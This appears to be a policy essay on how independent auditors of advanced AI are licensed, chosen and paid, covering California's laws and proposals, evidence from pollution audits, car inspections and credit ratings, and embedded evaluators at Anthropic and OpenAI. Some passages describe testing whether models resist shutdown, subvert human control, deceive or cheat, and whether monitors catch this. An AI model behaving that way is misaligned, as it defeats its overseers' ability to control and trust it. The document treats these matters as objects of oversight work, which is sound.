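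The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading about SB 813, which expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit. However, SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day after SB 813, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If these count as covered audits, the operators will have to buy them from registered auditors once the 2029 ban takes effect.

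Registration alone should not keep many competitors out. An auditor must pay an annual fee and supply information such as its qualifications, services and standard procedures. Licensed accountants and accounting firms in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements, because the state's accountancy board already supervises them. That gives accounting firms a small advantage over a new group of AI specialists, although much of what an AI audit requires is outside an accountant's training.

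To limit conflicts of interest, AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own earlier work and from taking on a client if they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the client. An earlier version would have prevented auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final version only stops them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore open negotiations as soon as the audit ends, and that prospect might affect the report.

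To become an IVO, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. SB 813 departs greatly from Hadfield and Clark's model because it sets no safety outcomes for IVOs to achieve. The state will judge an IVO's staff, independence and methods without having to check whether its clients' systems became safer. Under the June version of the bill, IVOs would have assessed whether systems "achieve demonstrable outcomes", but the legislature removed those words.

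Auditors therefore have to judge companies by the rules in other state laws. The most important of these laws for advanced AI is SB 53, passed in 2025, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. An audit under that law might find that a company fully complied with a weak framework.

An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This condition removes the crudest incentive to pass everyone. The limit to market rates does much less to prevent excess profits, because if only two organisations can do the work, the market rate is whatever they charge.

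The Government Operations Agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must address failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. High fees and long delays are not on the list. The agency could perhaps treat extreme overcharging as a question of integrity, but a rule that mentioned fees would be easier to defend.

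Existing IVOs may also influence who joins them, because the agency must consult auditors and IVOs, as appropriate, when it sets and revises the criteria for IVO status. Their experience will be useful, but the first IVOs would benefit from criteria that later applicants struggle to meet.

For now, a developer's freedom to refuse an audit is the main limit on rents. SB 813 also limits them by requiring the agency to let companies reuse their earlier audits for similar purposes where practicable. This makes it harder for an IVO to charge for repeating work that someone else has already done.

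Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought their deadlines forward. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the requirements for IVOs, eight months earlier than under SB 813. Sources differ on the date for the auditor registry. The law firm's note gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December for the main work on the registry. December is better supported, but on either date the registry should open more than a year before the ban on unregistered auditors begins.

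### The November proposal for compulsory verification

Newsom's order raised the possibility of requiring evaluators inside AI companies and of having developers' safety filings verified under "standards deemed adequate" by an IVO, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Under that wording, a private verifier could have both approved the standards and checked whether companies met them.

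The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The report recommends that the state set the standards itself. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, run continuing assessments and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This is close to the division of work that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Verifiers would still have considerable discretion, because they could test the same standard in different ways. For example, they could test a requirement to be able to shut down a model with one planned drill a year or with repeated attempts to make the shutdown fail.

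Verification would be compulsory at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would also consider having officials assign evaluations to IVOs instead of letting companies hire their own.

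The burden of proof may give verifiers their greatest power. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that campaigns for the plan, a company would have to prove that it was complying with the rules. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing any further models until it did. A verifier's report would presumably be the developer's best evidence. The verifier could not stop development by itself, but a late or inconclusive report could leave the developer unable to prove compliance, so a developer might pay a great deal for a prompt answer.

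Anthropic had proposed a milder requirement in June, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Developers would regularly have to engage at least one qualified evaluator, with no financial interest in the company, to publish a review of their risk reports. The evaluator would say whether any redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. Since each developer would apparently choose its own evaluator, it could avoid paying rents more easily than if the state assigned one. But the evaluators developers chose might be too lenient, and the main check on this would be that their reviews were published.

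The November recommendations are not law. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill, which he wanted passed before he left office. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the report and specifically mentioned independent verification, so the plan for verification does not depend entirely on Newsom's deadline.

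When the law takes effect depends on how the bill passes. Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, where Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ended. Developers could challenge the law in court, most likely on grounds of free speech, due process or California's power to regulate beyond its borders.

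| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | Each participating government | A government, which can authorise several bodies | The Government Operations Agency registers auditors and designates IVOs | The state |
| Who must have an audit | Companies the government chooses to cover | Nobody; developers opt in | Nobody under these two laws | Large developers of advanced models |
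| Who chooses the verifier | The company | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless officials assign one |
| Who pays | The company | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing |
| What the audit or certificate earns | Compliance with the duty to have a regulator | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse | Evidence that a court may consider | Evidence of compliance, which a court could require before further development |
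| How a verifier loses its status | The government withdraws the licence | The government withdraws authorisation | Removal from the registry for violations; loss of IVO status under procedures the agency must write | The state revokes the licence for inadequate independence or expertise |

### Limiting fees when verification is compulsory

None of these schemes caps the number of licences, so any shortage of verifiers would come from a lack of qualified organisations. Wiblin, who wants the plan in force within months, acknowledges that there are not yet enough evaluators to examine every leading developer in depth. If California made verification compulsory before more existed, a few organisations would have guaranteed customers. Waiting for more would leave the models without compulsory checks. Compulsory verification could also help increase the number of verifiers, since people have little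 reason to found one while nobody has to hire one.

Narrower licences might ease the shortage. An organisation such as SecureBio could qualify to test biological risks without employing experts in hacking and automated research. Several specialists could then share the work of examining one developer. Somebody would still have to combine their findings, and could miss a danger that fell between two specialisms.

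More competition will not always make verification cheaper, because there are so few customers. Suppose six developers need a verifier and each verifier must spend $30 million a year on staff, secure offices and computing. A single verifier could cover this cost by charging each developer $5 million. Three verifiers with two customers each would have to charge $15 million per developer just to break even. They might catch more problems, and the state could replace one without halting the whole system. But a government that wanted those benefits would have to accept the cost of three sets of equipment and expertise. If it preferred one or two large verifiers, it would need to inspect their accounts and set their fees, as it might for an electricity network.

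Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Having state officials assign verifiers to companies would reduce that pressure but, as with pooled funding, someone else would have to watch fees and delays. The state could fix the price in advance or ask several verifiers to bid for each assignment, although bidding only works if several are available.

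The proposed surcharge could make officials less eager to hold audit fees down, because it would fund CalCompute, a public programme meant to widen access to computing for AI. A 10% surcharge, for example, would raise $200,000 from a $2 million audit and $1 million from a $10 million audit. These sums are tiny for California, but they could matter to CalCompute and its supporters. A flat charge on each developer would fund the programme without giving anyone a reason to welcome expensive audits.

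The rules should also cover missed deadlines. If a verifier is late, the state could let the developer turn to another verifier or have public officials review the evidence. Treating a missed deadline as approval would spare the developer the wait but put the public at risk, since the hardest cases are the most likely to run late. The verifier should also be able to pause the deadline while the developer is withholding information.

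The November plan offers one way to judge verifiers by results. It would make developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report losses of control even when nobody was hurt. Such incidents should be more common than disasters, so officials could check sooner whether a verifier had missed a fault that later caused one. Officials would have to consider how much access the verifier had and how difficult its clients were, or verifiers might avoid the developers that most need examining.

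California could collect information about audit fees for a few years before making audits compulsory. Each IVO must already send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance, its funding sources and the information in its application. The legislature could require the report to also include the fee for each audit, the hours worked and the time from request to report. These figures would give officials some idea of normal costs.

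## Choosing and paying the verifier

Under a client-pays system, a developer that dislikes its verifier's report can hire a different verifier next time. If some verifiers are slightly more lenient, developers will tend to choose them, and the stricter ones will lose work until they relax their standards or close. AI verification is too new to show how strong this effect would be, so the best evidence comes from pollution audits, car inspections and bond ratings.

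### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not stay with one factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

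Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements.

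The four economists worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement among 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and assigned each of those a random auditor. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered a proper audit and left a small profit. Engineering colleges that did not compete for audit work then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

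Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, where a report would attract little attention, but the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

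The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the use of more honest auditors cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

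Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom took severe action over smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better reports mattered mainly to factories that expected punishment. An honest AI verifier would likewise have little effect on a developer that expected the government to ignore the verifier's findings.

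Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped, though the researchers did not randomize when they began. They argue that the parts support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

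The fixed fee also protected the factories from their auditors. Without it, random assignment would have replaced capture by the factories with capture by the auditors. A factory could not dismiss the auditor it was assigned, so an auditor free to set its own fee could have charged whatever the factory would pay to avoid a bad report.

The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. J-PAL reports that in 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that gives neither auditors nor regulators any say in who audits whom. Factories still pay for their audits, but the amount is fixed and they can no longer choose the auditor.

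AI verification would be harder to back-check. A college can measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar number. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test if the developer had kept the same version of the model, but many of the important questions, such as whether a company's security is good enough, call for judgement, and two honest evaluators could disagree about them. Few organisations could do the back-checks without also competing for the original work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of time, which would suit embedded evaluators. But their experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually begin colluding with auditors.

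### Fixed fees when the client can still choose

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions, but the state sets the fee, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests by 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made garages more lenient.

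A garage's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is about one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect of one rival is small, but further rivals added to it, up to the sixth.

The researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area, because neighbourhoods with many garages might have had cleaner cars. Facilities that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies, have no customers to lose, and they were not more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. It increased leniency more at new garages, which most needed customers, than at established ones. The study wasn't an experiment, but it is hard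 to think of an explanation other than competition for customers that fits all of these patterns.

Garages gained from leniency because most of their money came from repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and servicing a single car could be worth more than $2,000 a year. Setting a fixed test fee did not remove this incentive and may have strengthened it, since garages that could not compete on price had to attract drivers in some other way.

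A state that capped AI audit fees but let developers choose their verifiers could get the same result. The risk would be greatest with verifiers that have other business with AI companies, as Accenture does with Anthropic, because they might stand to lose much more than the audit fee. A state that caps fees therefore also needs rules on who chooses the verifier and what else the verifier may sell.

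Public inspections did not eliminate the problem either. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, including at least one at every garage. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the seller of the bond usually pays them. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled loans into new securities and sold them with AAA ratings, the safest grade. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give AAA would have lost its share of a booming market, while any punishment for bad ratings was years away.

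Academic studies give this account some support. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that, at one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the staff closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond sellers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the seller-paid agency had more business at stake. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

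The agencies also benefited from rules that required ratings. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission formally recognised certain agencies, and financial regulators used their ratings to decide which bonds a bank or fund could hold, or how much capital it had to hold against them. A bond seller without a recognised rating lost many potential buyers. The law professor Frank Partnoy said the agencies sold "regulatory licences", meaning that bond sellers paid for access to those buyers even if the rating contained no new information. In the earlier fee calculation, the rules raised L, the loss from going without the service, and the small number of recognised agencies limited competition.

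The agencies could therefore both earn rents and be lax. Competition didn't remove the rents because bond sellers had little reason to shop around on price. Suppose a bank is selling $1 billion of bonds, and a top rating would lower the interest by half a percentage point, saving $5 million a year. If one agency charges $400,000 but has doubts about the bonds, the bank will gladly pay $600,000 to another that has no doubts.

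An AI developer that loses $50 million for every month its model stays off the market would choose a faster verifier over one with a lower fee. As long as developers choose their own verifiers, adding more verifiers could make the checks quicker and more lenient without making them much cheaper.

Reformers have mostly let the seller keep choosing its verifier. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, obtained an agreement that rating agencies would be paid in advance. This made it harder for a bank to withhold payment over a disappointing rating, but the bank could still use a different agency next time. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any field that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

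### Whom the verifier depends on instead

If developers don't choose their verifiers, the verifiers depend on whoever does. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors so that none stayed with one company too long.

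A verifier that offended the fund's managers might lose all its work at once, because it would have no other customers. The companies would also keep some influence while contributions were voluntary, because a large contributor could threaten to leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that industry help write the requirements for assessors, which would give companies another way to influence verification.

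A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to leave, but it would make verifiers depend on the legislature that sets it. A levy based on capital spending would also give verifiers as a group a financial interest in faster AI growth, even though they may have to recommend slowing down. At a rate of 0.05%, for example, a developer that cut its capital spending from $100 billion to $60 billion would pay $30 million instead of $50 million. A flat charge per developer would remove that interest in growth but would burden small developers more heavily, unless the law exempted them.

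To set a fixed fee, someone has to know what a good audit costs. In Gujarat the researchers could start from the regulator's own charges for sampling and add a margin. AI evaluation has no such price list, so whoever set the fee would rely heavily on cost figures from the verifiers. Too low a fee would encourage verifiers to skimp, and too high a fee would give them a state-approved rent.

If officials assign verifiers, which CalMatters reports California may consider, the verifiers have a reason to please those officials. A governor's office could also send a lenient verifier to a company it favoured and a harsh one to a company it was quarrelling with. Choosing verifiers by lottery prevents this, but the result still depends on which verifiers are eligible. If only two qualify, a developer can prepare for both. A simple lottery also gives a mediocre verifier as much work as an excellent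 one, and could send biologists to examine a company's defences against hackers.

Philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap so far, and it makes a verifier financially independent of both the companies and the state. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small for the job. A verifier funded by grants also depends on its donors' concerns and may neglect a danger that interests none of them. If donors own shares in AI companies, their money brings back some of the conflict of interest it was meant to avoid.

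Of these arrangements, a levy with fixed fees and random selection among suitably qualified verifiers has the best evidence behind it, because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would still need back-checks and enough verifiers to make random selection worthwhile.

### Paying for vigilance

Whoever pays the verifier must also decide what to pay for. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model of a regulatory market to argue that rewarding a verifier for each violation it finds would fail, although it seems efficient because the money goes only to verifiers that find something.

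In the model, a government requires AI companies to use private regulators, and each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a lax one never does. Two companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company 50% faster but exposes it to a 60% risk of disaster, and a company that is caught must slow to half the safe speed. Companies see how careful the regulator is before they act, so they can choose to be safe always, never, or only under a careful regulator.

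Careful regulation costs 1 unit more than lax regulation, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. Under "Bounty Incentives", a regulator receives the payment for catching unsafe behaviour. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it receives the payment by default but loses it if the government discovers that it missed an unsafe company. The model's formulas give these profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
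|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the threat of detection. Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters these companies from unsafe behavior, so it finds nothing and doesn't recover what it invested. Under the vigilant scheme, the same regulator keeps its payment because there was nothing to miss, while a lax regulator forfeits its payment.

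A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of careful work even if companies are never safe, but a larger bounty would not help. If it were 2 units, a careful regulator facing reckless companies would earn 0.2. Companies that noticed its methods would then stop being reckless, leaving it no bounties to collect, and its profit would fall back to −1.

Bova and colleagues then let regulators and companies gradually copy whatever earns their peers the most. With bounties, regulators end up lax and companies unsafe wherever recklessness benefits a company but harms society. With vigilant payments, many, but not all, regulators become careful. Once companies are routinely safe, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (top row of the table), so regulators become lax and some companies become unsafe again.

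The vigilant scheme also depends on the government discovering misses, and the formulas assume that it discovers every one. Suppose it discovers only a share q of them and pays g. When companies are safe only under a careful regulator, the careful regulator earns g − 1 and the lax one expects (1 − q) × g. Careful work is more profitable only if q × g is greater than 1. A government that found one miss in ten would have to pay more than 10 units instead of just over 1. Bova and colleagues agree that the scheme works only if the government can monitor AI companies independently.

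Their model also leaves out the main problem with client-pays, which is that companies can choose lenient regulators or reward them for leniency. The researchers do expect companies to pay more for a regulator that is likely to judge them favourably. The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than the market for advanced AI. It is most useful as a warning to whoever runs a levy or a fund. Paying verifiers per violation would reward them least when they had made companies careful, and it might tempt them to exaggerate. Gujarat's bonus avoided this because auditors earned it for accurate readings, whether or not those readings favoured the factory.

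### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a verifier will lose $10 million in fees if it fails a client. If it passes the client dishonestly, it keeps the fees but may be found out and penalised. Considering money alone, honesty pays only if:

chance of detection × penalty > $10 million

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million |
| 20% | $50 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
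| 90% | $11.1 million |

Many AI evaluators could not pay the larger fines. Koivula and Tlaie describe assessors as mostly small organisations, and $100 million is at least twice what they would expect the biggest-spending company to put into their fund. A small nonprofit would go bankrupt before paying that much, and raising a fine beyond an organisation's total assets adds no deterrence. If a verifier had $15 million in total assets, the chance of detection would have to be above 67% for a fine to deter it.

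Big accounting firms could pay large fines, but regulators may not impose them. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000, according to Scholl. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $74,500, which would outweigh only fees smaller than that.

More back-checks would reduce the penalty needed, especially for verifiers that make many separate judgements. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and someone repeats a random 20% of all readings, the chance of catching at least one false reading is about 89%. With three false readings, it is about 49%. An AI verifier that issues a few long reports a year is closer to the second case, so back-checking individual tests within a report would make sense.

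Losing a licence can also be a penalty, and its size depends on how profitable the licence is. A verifier that expects to make $5 million a year for ten more years has $50 million to lose (without discounting future profits). A 20% chance of detection would be about enough to deter it from cheating. A verifier that only breaks even has nothing to lose except its reputation and its staff's jobs.

A moderately profitable verifier may be harder to corrupt than a struggling one, which complicates the case against rents. But profit helps only if someone checks the verifier's work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying verifiers generously without supervising them would lead to high fees and lax checks, much as happened with the rating agencies.

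The cheapest solution is to reduce the $10 million that the verifier gains from a false pass. If it receives the same fee and the same future assignments whatever it concludes, neither rewards a false pass, and a small penalty is enough to deter one. Bribes or the hope of a job with the developer could still sway the verifier, but regulators can at least prohibit both the payments and the hiring.

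### Scholl's objection to a market of verifiers

Scholl argues that licensed AI verifiers competing for clients would do the minimum the government required and otherwise try to be fast and cheap, because "anything else is bad business". He does not expect customers to correct this. Building buyers want a building to meet the fire code, but some AI buyers might prefer a developer with an undemanding verifier, because that developer would appear to spend its time on features. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither bought nor sold it.

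He also thinks that the obvious cure, assigning clients to verifiers by lot, would defeat the purpose of the market. It would remove the competitive pressure that is supposed to make verifiers invent better tests.

Defenders of licensed competition, including Hadfield and Clark, rely on government audits and the threat of losing a licence to deter verifiers from being lax. Bova and colleagues add that a powerful company would find it harder to collude with many regulators with overlapping duties than with a single public one. Scholl questions whether the threat of losing a licence would deter them, because the rating agencies also had government certification, and governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. AI verification would start with even fewer firms.

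The argument about overlapping duties is stronger than the New York evidence suggests. A driver needs only one garage to pass the car, so each additional garage is another chance to find a lenient one. If a developer had to satisfy two verifiers, finding one lenient verifier would not be enough. But the developer would have to pay for two audits, and California's shortage of verifiers would get worse.

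Verifiers can still compete under random assignment. A fund or state agency could give more work, or better-paid work, to those whose findings held up best in back-checks. Verifiers would then compete to impress an organisation that wants accurate reports, and would still have a reason to invent better tests. Gujarat's bonus worked in a similar way, but the number of audits assigned to each firm depended only on how many it could handle.

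Scholl's objection therefore applies most strongly to schemes in which the developer chooses the verifier. If verifiers are assigned instead, the difficulty becomes measuring their accuracy. One way would be to plant a known flaw in a test model and see which verifiers find it. A theoretical paper by Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, proposes a similar test for monitors, in which what they are supposed to detect is secretly changed. A verifier could do well on planted flaws and still miss one that nobody had thought of, but it would still be better for verifiers to compete on finding flaws than on overlooking them.

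## What evaluators inside AI companies may see and publish

A verifier can report only what the company lets it see and publish, no matter who chooses and pays it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with several outside evaluators. Both companies describe these evaluators as independent, but the terms differ considerably, sometimes between evaluators at the same company. Most of the clauses restrict the evaluator, which has little bargaining power as long as the company can refuse to let it in. If a law or public pressure forced companies to let evaluators in, the companies would need some protection from them too.

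### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Reuters reports that Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact what they write. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and also gets access like an employee's.

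SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. This puts SecureBio in an awkward position, because Anthropic can block the review and will then decide whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier.

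METR's six embedded staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

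These terms look better than the ones METR had for its study of Anthropic's pace, from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. It is hard to say how much more readers would have seen under the new terms. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A list limited to customer data, legal advice and model architecture would cover little of that information, but a category for training methods would probably cover much of it. The first report from the embedded team should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

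Even with heavy redactions, the earlier study revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that no outsider could have found. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one.

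### Accenture's conflict of interest and METR's money

Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic admits that this funding arrangement is not ideal. When it announced the deal, it said that funding should eventually come "from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

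On 18 September, the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings. Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools appears to break the condition about other business. The signatories object to evaluators' fees only when they depend on the findings, which is a weak standard given how much ordinary client-pays arrangements biased auditors in Gujarat.

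Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group may not, and it has the money to hire. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive. Anthropic can therefore bring in other evaluators, and Accenture can work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, though it would presumably want to keep all of them happy.

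Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture's share would average at least $200 million a year, about fifteen times the $13.6 million that METR received in 2024. METR has since secured commitments of roughly $71 million, but Accenture, which has the clearest conflict of interest, may still grow much faster as an evaluator than METR, which refuses payment.

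METR relies on donations, but it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in a single investigation. That is about 3% of what it received in 2024, so it could probably have paid for that investigation itself. But if a company withdrew METR's access, METR could not buy it anywhere else.

METR's refusal of payment has not satisfied critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Friendships and shared donors can affect judgement. The best available evidence of whether they have done so here is METR's published work on Anthropic, much of which is unflattering. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, to the sample size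 and wording of a staff survey the company had relied on. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders still could not tell if a friendly evaluator had softened its language or overlooked something.

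### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations that will each examine something different.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

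METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. It can question copies of the model saved during the run and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR decides what to look for within that run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a further test of the monitors.

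Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. It can read the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to outsiders.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a far bigger conflict of interest than one hoping for another contract, so an independence rule should cover takeover talks as well as ownership.

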